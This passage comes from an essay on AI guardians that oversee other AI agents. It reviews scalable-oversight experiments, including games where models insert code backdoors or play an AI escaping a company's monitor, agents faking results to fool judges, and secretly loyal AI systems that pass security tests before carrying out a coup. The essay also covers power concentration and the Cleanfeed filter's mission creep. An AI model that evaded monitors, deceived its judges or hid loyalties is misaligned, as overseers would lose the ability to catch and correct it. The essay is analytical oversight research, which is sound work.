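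In new areas of science, a guard may have no existing data to check a proposal against. If an agent proposes to make a molecule that nobody has made before, the guard can't look up whether it is poisonous, so it has to predict the effects itself or reject the proposal.

### Four games between a guard and a Houdini

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI that may be better at the task than its supervisor. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on difficult questions than the assistant alone or people working without it. But the assistant was not trying to mislead them, as an agent checked by a guardian might be.

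Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Max Tegmark was one of the group. They set language models against each other in four games, in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers, who are the Guards, try to identify one secret Mafia player. The Mafia player eliminates a villager every night, and the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out every day.
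- **Debate:** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard decides who is right without access to the article that contains the answer.
- **Backdoor Code:** Houdini adds a hidden fault to a program. The program must still pass its original tests, but give a wrong result for an input that Houdini chooses. The Guard reads the code and says whether it contains a backdoor.
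- **Wargames:** Houdini plays an AI that wants to escape from a company, and the Guard plays the monitor. A third model narrates events over five simulated months and then decides whether the AI escaped.

Engels and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When the ratings are equal, each side has an even chance of winning. A Guard 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, one 400 points behind about 9%, and one 800 points behind about 1%.

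Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues related this rating to the model's rating in each role. They expected the role rating to stay low until the general rating passed some minimum, then rise steadily, and level off once a model had mastered the game. A 400-point gap in general rating can therefore correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

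They then studied a chain of guards. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted if it passes and then checks the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds. The table applies their formula to a gap of 400 points in general ability, assuming that one point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides.

| Chance that the whole chain succeeds | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
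|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has the advantage at equal ability | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | 50% | 58% | 56% |

In the even game, a chain is worse than a single check because the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier steps. The chain helps only when the game already favours the Guard, and then only slightly.

For the real games, Engels and colleagues used the measured ratings and the best number of steps to estimate that a general gap of 400 points would give success rates of 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing at random.

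These rates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The models also acted as escapees because they were prompted to, and the games are much simpler than real attacks. The rates do show that a chain of weaker guards can't be assumed safe, but they poorly predict how well any real guardian would work.

The ratings within the measured range are more informative about Bengio's claim. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis hardly did. In Mafia both improved, but Guards improved faster. Houdinis gained much more than Guards only in Backdoor Code, because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger model's version was no harder to detect. So in most of these games a Guard needed ability, but how much depended more on the task than on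 its opponent. That could change if models get better at deception. In Wargames, weak and strong Houdinis used roughly the same strategies, which may be why the strong ones didn't win more often.

Engels and colleagues also consider the case where people have to repeat the oversight and any failure means permanent loss of control. A process that succeeds 99% of the time would have about an even chance of failing at least once in 69 rounds. A missed action by a coding agent is rarely that serious, but when it could be, a 99% success rate is too low for repeated use.

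### Later experiments with weaker judges

*Variation in Verification* (2025) confirms that more capable models are harder to check. Checkers were less likely to reject wrong answers when those answers came from more capable models. Replacing a small open-weight checker with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o helped little on hard problems or against strong models, where GPT-4o also struggled. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current frontier model might do much better.

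A weak judge can do better with help from a stronger critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In one version, only the solver argued for its answer. In the other, a critic as strong as the solver said whether it agreed and why.

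The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100. In one of these pairs, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the problems alone, while the solver could solve 62.5%. The judges improved mainly because they approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to accept its objections without checking them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange and takes less computation.

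So a guard can be much weaker than the agent if a strong and honest critic shows it where to look. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive a judge, whereas Elasky and colleagues let their critics say what they actually concluded. They tested only problems whose answers a program can check, and by their own account it is a hypothesis that critics would help on other problems.

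*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a guardian needn't be as capable as the AI it checks. A language model answers small factual questions about what an agent did, and a logic program combines the answers. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, and if the agent books a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on the 15th. The logic program can't overlook this mismatch, whereas a language model judging the whole trip might.

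On a test of detecting faked results, ordinary AI judges were 78–85% accurate when judging agents with 7 billion parameters but only 62–71% accurate when judging agents with 72 billion. With the new method, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, even when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the largest agents.

The method did less well on two other tests, covering unsafe behaviour and users' instructions, where it scored between 64% and 84% even though a frontier model answered the questions. Zhou and colleagues also took the majority verdict of three frontier models as the truth, so their figures measure agreement with stronger AI. Most of the remaining errors came from turning plain language into rules and facts, and the logic program can't correct them. An agent that knew the method could aim its deception at the small questions.

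### What a guardian at the frontier costs

If Bengio's 2025 statement is right, somebody has to train a second model as strong as the agent. Wiblin estimated that this would double the computing cost, and Bengio thought that was roughly right. The owner would also have to pay to train a new guardian whenever the most capable models improved.

LawZero can't afford to build a full-scale model, which Bengio expects to cost billions. Its donations and the government funding it announced in September 2026 total at most about US$250 million. Even if the model cost only US$2 billion, that budget would cover about an eighth of it, and LawZero also has to pay for researchers and offices.

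Wiblin said that AI companies were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and training. Even $200 billion, the lowest figure that fits his description, is about 800 times LawZero's budget. The comparison is rough because most of that money doesn't go into training any one model, but LawZero is clearly far from the frontier.

Only the largest AI companies, and perhaps some governments, could therefore own a guardian at the frontier. Everyone else would have to get one from them, and the sellers would often have made the agents too. Bengio hopes that a small demonstration will persuade companies to pay for the full version. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might be most willing to take a risk on a different method. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named one.

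### Managing with a weaker guardian

Bengio now says that a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent it checks because it specialises in predicting harm, and that only his planned Scientist AI agent would have to match the strongest models. The claim about guardrails is plausible for an agent that books trips or edits files, because most of that agent's skills have nothing to do with recognising damage. It is less plausible for an agent that designs viruses, since a guardrail can't judge the danger without knowing much of the same biology.

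Another approach is to limit the agent so that a weaker guardian can follow what it does. The 400-point advantage in the table raised the chance of success in a single check from 9% to 50% without making the Guard smarter. An operator could create a similar advantage by letting an agent change a customer database only through 20 approved operations, each of which staff can undo within a day. The guardian would then have to judge familiar operations instead of any program the agent might write. But the agent couldn't do anything the operator hadn't anticipated, which may be what the customer wanted a capable agent for.

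Guardians could also share existing frontier models. Apollo Research's Watcher pays for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a weak judge could rent a strong critic in the same way. The critic would run only for doubtful actions, so the customer wouldn't pay for a second frontier model. The supplier could withdraw access at any time, however. An open-weight model avoids that dependence, though even the leading ones are some months behind the frontier. That lag should matter little for checking a budget but a great deal for spotting a new kind of attack.

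Bengio would like a coalition of countries to fund the most advanced AI together. If training cost two billion US dollars and ten countries split the bill, each would pay 200 million, about as much as Canada and Germany together have promised LawZero. Many rich countries could afford that, but keeping up with every new generation of models would cost much more.

Slower development would give the builders of guardians time to catch up. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and an agreement could delay the release of a stronger agent until an independent guardian had shown that it could check that agent. Slowing down would help only if work on guardians continued at full speed.

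## Concentration of power and mission creep across the proposals

A guardian capable enough to stop a dangerous agent is also useful to people with other aims. The table compares the main proposals since 2022 with Goertzel's AI nanny on the four questions where the nanny did badly.

| Proposal | Number of guardians | Who can switch them off | Who sets the scope | What ends the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
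| Goertzel's AI nanny | One | Nobody | Its builders, once | 200 years |
| Gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI | One for each system it guards | The system's operator, unless a law requires it | Whoever writes the specification, ideally after public deliberation | Nothing stated |
| Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking hardware | One in every device, all on one global standard | Only people whom the "meta-contracts" authorise | Whoever writes the standard | Nothing stated |
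| ARIA's toolkit | As many as people build with it | Each user | Each user | Funding stops in 2027, but the tools remain |
| LawZero's guardrail | One predictor, with a copy for each customer | The customer | Designers define harm; Bengio wants society to set the limit | Nothing stated |
| Monitors on sale in 2026 | Several competing products | The user or the customer's administrators | The maker's template and the customer's rules | The customer's decision |
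| Project Glasswing and its successor | One company's models, for approved defenders | Anthropic, or the US government by order | Anthropic, together with the government for the least restricted access | Nothing stated |
| Amodei's coalition | One alliance with several national forces | No body named | Member governments | Nothing stated |
| Bengio's network | Several laboratories | The umbrella organisation, or a host government by seizure | The participating democracies | Nothing, as long as rogue AI is possible |
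| Buterin's d/acc | Very many | Each owner | Each owner or community | The owner's decision |

Most of the newer proposals have more than one guardian and someone who can switch each one off. The last column has improved least, and the nanny is the only guardian here with a fixed end date. Buterin's "soft pause" has a kind of expiry, since chips would need new signatures every week. But if nobody signed, the owners would lose the use of their chips and the signing bodies would keep their power.

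An off switch that lets a hospital remove a faulty monitor also lets a criminal run an agent unmonitored.

### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describe the most extreme form of concentrated power. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials who go along with it, and enough refusals can stop one. AI that could do those people's jobs would remove the obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three routes:

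- A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The leaders of an AI project build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few people in a company or government keep to themselves an AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

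"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that AI companies write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier models with several outside groups. It also recommends that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, watch the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The argument assumes AI that is more broadly capable than people, so past coups can't show how likely such a takeover is, though they do show how much a plotter gains by not needing anyone's consent.

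A guardrail could block orders that a human soldier might refuse. Suppose an army's AI agents run behind a check that blocks any order to detain members of parliament. A general planning a coup would have to remove the check first, and somebody might notice. This works only if the general can't rewrite the rules, and most monitors on sale let the maker and the customer set them. Anthropic's auto mode checks whether the user agreed to an action. The general would agree to every action, so a monitor of this sort would make the AI troops more obedient.

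Better verification could also help a general planning a coup. A proof that a drone acts only on orders signed with one person's key is a good safety property because it keeps hackers out, but the general would want the same guarantee.

Gatekeepers do better against secret loyalties because they check an agent's actions regardless of its motives. An agent that secretly serves the head of an AI company still can't get a forbidden action past a sound proof checker, though it can do anything the specification fails to forbid. A monitor from a different company also helps, since the plotters would have to corrupt both companies' systems. The danger is greatest when one company supplies both the agent and its guard, because the same few insiders could tamper with both.

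LawZero's theorem offers little protection against deliberate concentration of power, because it covers only hidden goals that arise by accident. The audits in the White House Accord measure a company's controls against the company's own intentions, so they would expose a rogue employee but might not expose a rogue chief executive.

Guardians affect exclusive access in less obvious ways. When a company withholds a dangerous model from the public, its staff still have access, and a longer delay means they are the only ones with access for longer. Anthropic therefore made misuse by insiders somewhat harder when it shared Mythos Preview with Glasswing's partners, regardless of how it chose them. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would also help, because outsiders would at least know what insiders had.

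Bengio's network would give several laboratories comparable models, so no single group could count on surprising the others. Amodei's coalition carries a greater risk of concentrated power, because the leading member's government would hold the strongest tools and each member would have to enforce the domestic safeguards against itself. Buterin's approach leaves the least room for exclusive access, but it would also give criminals more access.

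### When everyone depends on the same supplier

A supplier can gain great power over others without planning a coup or even wanting the power. Suppose hospitals choose among five brands of AI monitor, each with a fifth of the market. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, and one divided by that sum gives the effective number of suppliers, which here is 1/(5 × 0.2²) = 5. Now suppose four of the brands send their doubtful cases to the same frontier model, while the fifth uses another. The two models have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the effective number of model suppliers is only 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. If both models run on one manufacturer's chips, the effective number of chip suppliers is 1.

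The figures are invented, but real products are layered this way. Apollo rents the models for its Watcher product from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells both AI chips and the safety platform that runs on them, and Anthropic is adding part of that platform to its own service. A customer who buys two monitors for safety may unknowingly rely on one supplier for both.

A dominant supplier of checks could withdraw its service, as Anthropic had to when the US government ordered foreign nationals off Fable 5. It could also change what counts as harm for every customer by editing one template. A monitor has to read the commands it judges, so if hospitals, banks and ministries all sent their agents' commands to one company, that company would know more about their daily work than any regulator does. Customers who run the monitor on their own machines avoid this last problem.

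Buying guardians from several suppliers helps, but the buyer then has to decide how to combine their answers. If all three guardians must approve an action, any one supplier can stop the work by withdrawing. If one approval is enough, an agent needs to fool only the most lenient guardian. A rule that two of the three must approve still works after one supplier withdraws, but the remaining two must then both approve every action.

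The proof-based proposals make customers less dependent on their suppliers, because anyone can rewrite a proof checker of a few hundred lines. A customer that loses access to the frontier model that found its proofs can't easily find new ones, but the old proofs stay valid. An open-weight monitor offers some of the same independence, since its maker can stop updating it but can't switch off downloaded copies.

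Chips are a harder case because few buyers could make their own. At present, a chip keeps working even if its maker and buyer have a dispute. If chips needed weekly signatures to keep running, as in Buterin's proposal, owning one would be more like renting it. A version with a single signatory would be one of the most concentrated arrangements of power.

### Three kinds of mission creep

Dependence on a few suppliers also makes it easier to repurpose a guardian, because whoever wants the change has to persuade or compel only a few companies.

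A guardian's mission can expand when the definition of harm widens, even if the system works as before. White Circle already offers filters for content ranging from hostile instructions hidden in text to "inappropriate humour". The guardian can also gain new powers over the same harm, for example when a monitor that only reported on agents becomes able to stop them. Finally, other people can adopt its technology for purposes its builders never intended.

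Each kind of mission creep needs its own protection. A precise specification that only a public process can amend makes it harder to widen the definition. Engineers can limit new powers by not connecting the guardian to anything it could act on. Adoption by others is the hardest to prevent, because later users haven't made the same promises as the builders.

### How a filter against child abuse came to protect watch brands

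An English precedent shows how a filtering system can pass to new users. In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched a filter called Cleanfeed to block images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works against such images, sends providers an encrypted list of web addresses that it updates twice a day. Cleanfeed picks out requests to computers that host a listed page, then checks the exact address and blocks only the listed pages. The process is automatic and cheap to run.

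Six film studios wanted BT to use this filter against Newzbin2, a members-only site that helped people find pirated films and reassemble them. An English court had already issued an injunction against its predecessor, but the operation then moved abroad, where the studios could no longer reach the operators, so they turned to BT as an internet provider. BT objected that it merely carried traffic and did not know of any particular infringement. Prosser (2011), in *Court Requires ISP to Block Access to Site Providing Links*, explains that the court thought it enough for BT to know in general terms that people were using Newzbin2 to infringe copyright on a large scale.

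On 28 July 2011, Judge Richard Arnold ruled for the studios in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation and others -v- British Telecommunications PLC* (2011). BT chose not to appeal. In the BBC's *BT ordered to block links to Newzbin 2 website*, a council member of the internet providers' trade association complained that the court was now sending Cleanfeed far more traffic than it had been handling. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, asked who would decide what people could see online.

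The final order, which SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reprints, gave BT 14 days to comply and allowed it to do so by using Cleanfeed. It also let the studios add addresses by writing to BT, provided that each address served mainly to reach Newzbin2. Private companies could therefore add entries, within limits set by a judge, to a filter that BT had installed to combat child abuse.

More claimants followed. By October 2014 film studios, record companies and football's Premier League had obtained blocking orders against 41 sites, by the count in Arnold (2014), in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*. In that case the owner of Cartier and other luxury brands wanted providers to block six sites that sold counterfeit goods. Parliament had passed a law allowing such orders for copyright but none for trade marks. Arnold granted the orders anyway, "after some hesitation",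 under the court's general powers. By then BT had bought another filtering system, which it used alongside Cleanfeed to carry out court orders. The same system ran BT's parental controls, which had 17 categories, including games and social networking.

This expansion did not require anyone to act in bad faith. Piracy and counterfeiting were illegal, a judge approved each extension, and Cleanfeed went on blocking child abuse images. The courts would probably have extended blocking even if no one had filtered child abuse images first, since Sky, another provider, built a separate system purely for the copyright orders. But Cleanfeed made the first order easy to obey, and a concentrated market made the later ones effective. Five providers served about 95% of British broadband users, so a claimant needed orders against only five companies to reach almost everyone.

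Arnold worried about how far website blocking would go. Cartier's owner had identified about 239,000 potentially infringing sites and confirmed about 46,000. Arnold therefore added a "sunset clause", under which a block would lapse after a fixed period, provisionally two years, unless the providers agreed to continue it or the court renewed it. Earlier orders had been open-ended. He also required the page shown in place of a blocked site to name whoever obtained the order, and he gave affected subscribers the right to ask the court to lift the order.

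Cost also limited the use of blocking orders. An unopposed copyright application cost the film studios around £14,000 per site. At that price, orders against all 46,000 confirmed sites would cost about £644m. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that trade mark owners must also pay providers' costs of carrying out the blocks, according to UKSC Blog's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Telecommunications Plc & Anor* (2018).

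A guardian AI that reads rules in plain language would remove most of that limit, because its owner could add a prohibition by writing one sentence. Arnold's other safeguards would carry over more easily. Rules could expire unless renewed, a refusal could name who asked for the rule, and people affected by a rule could challenge it. Judging by the table's last column, designers of guardians have rarely considered expiry.

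### One proposal that grew and one that shrank

The Scientist AI proposal has expanded to include more powers. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described only a predictor without goals or memory, but LawZero now plans to build an agent as well. Bengio made this change himself in response to demand for agents. The definition of harm has not changed, and no outsider has taken control of the system. Any guardian whose builder needs customers or influence will face similar pressure.

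He announced the change openly, and a customer could use the guardrail without the agent. But the planned powers have grown faster than the published guarantees, which cover only the predictor. A buyer who remembers the original promise of an AI without goals might assume that promise also applies to the agent.

ARIA's programme dropped its ambition for an international gatekeeper and turned to tools for verified software. This is the clearest case in the table of a guardian's remit shrinking, though the programme changed course because of the speed of AI progress, not out of caution about power.

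Ammann has meanwhile made the tools more general, and she expects other people to build the most important uses after the programme ends. ARIA therefore wants the tools to be put to new uses, as happened by accident with Cleanfeed, and hopes that the new users will have good purposes. But a toolkit that can verify a firewall could also verify a filter that blocks newspapers.

Ammann treats this as an open problem, which she calls stewardship. She asks what would keep institutions that use the tools answerable and open to challenge, and whether they can adopt the technology without losing the channels through which people now hold them accountable. ARIA can pay researchers to study this until the end of 2027, but an open-source licence gives it little control over what users do with the tools.

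### A component without goals or reach

Bengio's original design suggests that both objections might disappear if the guardian were a predictor that only returns a probability. Unlike the nanny, such a predictor has no goals that more power would advance, so it has no reason to extend its control. It can't resist replacement, because it doesn't act and nothing in it aims at its own survival. Bengio adds in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold what it knows, but it would not lie.

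The best version of this argument is that somebody would still control the predictor, but this would be progress. Nobody has ever solved the problem that a superintelligent guardian with its own goals would present, whereas societies already have elections, courts, competitors and a free press for dealing with a company or minister who abuses power. If the predictor's owner abuses it, people can remove the owner and keep the predictor.

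However, Cleanfeed had no goals either. It only compared addresses with a list, yet its remit expanded from blocking child abuse material to blocking film piracy because people with legitimate interests found it useful.

A predictor that accepts any definition of harm would be easier to redirect. Suppose a ministry uses AI agents to answer letters and publish reports, and a guardrail blocks any action that the predictor gives more than a 0.05 probability of causing harm. An official changes the definition of harm from "someone is physically injured" to "public confidence in the ministry falls". The predictor estimates the new probability as honestly as the old one, and the guardrail starts blocking letters and reports that contain bad news. The predictor's honesty makes it more useful to the official, who doesn't have to worry that it has its own agenda.

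Bengio accepts much of this. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has given itself a prominent board partly for that reason. The board can decide whom LawZero works with and on what terms, but it has less influence over a government that builds its own predictor from LawZero's published mathematics. Bengio expects a full-scale system to cost billions, so mostly states and the largest companies could copy it, and these are the groups that people worried about concentrated power have in mind.

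If LawZero's assumptions hold, a guardian without goals won't seize power or extend its own remit, and people can correct its mistakes, which Goertzel's nanny did not allow. The objection still applies to the guardian's owner, who decides what the predictor counts as harm, where the limit lies and whose agents it checks, because neither a proof nor an honest estimate restricts those choices.

The remaining problem is more serious if elections and courts can no longer restrain officials. They work partly because other people have to carry out an official's decisions and can refuse or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI could make those people unnecessary. In a ministry where clerks still send the letters, someone would probably notice that the definition of harm had changed. If AI agents replaced the clerks, only the guardrail could block an order, and the official who gave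 the order would also write the guardrail's rules.
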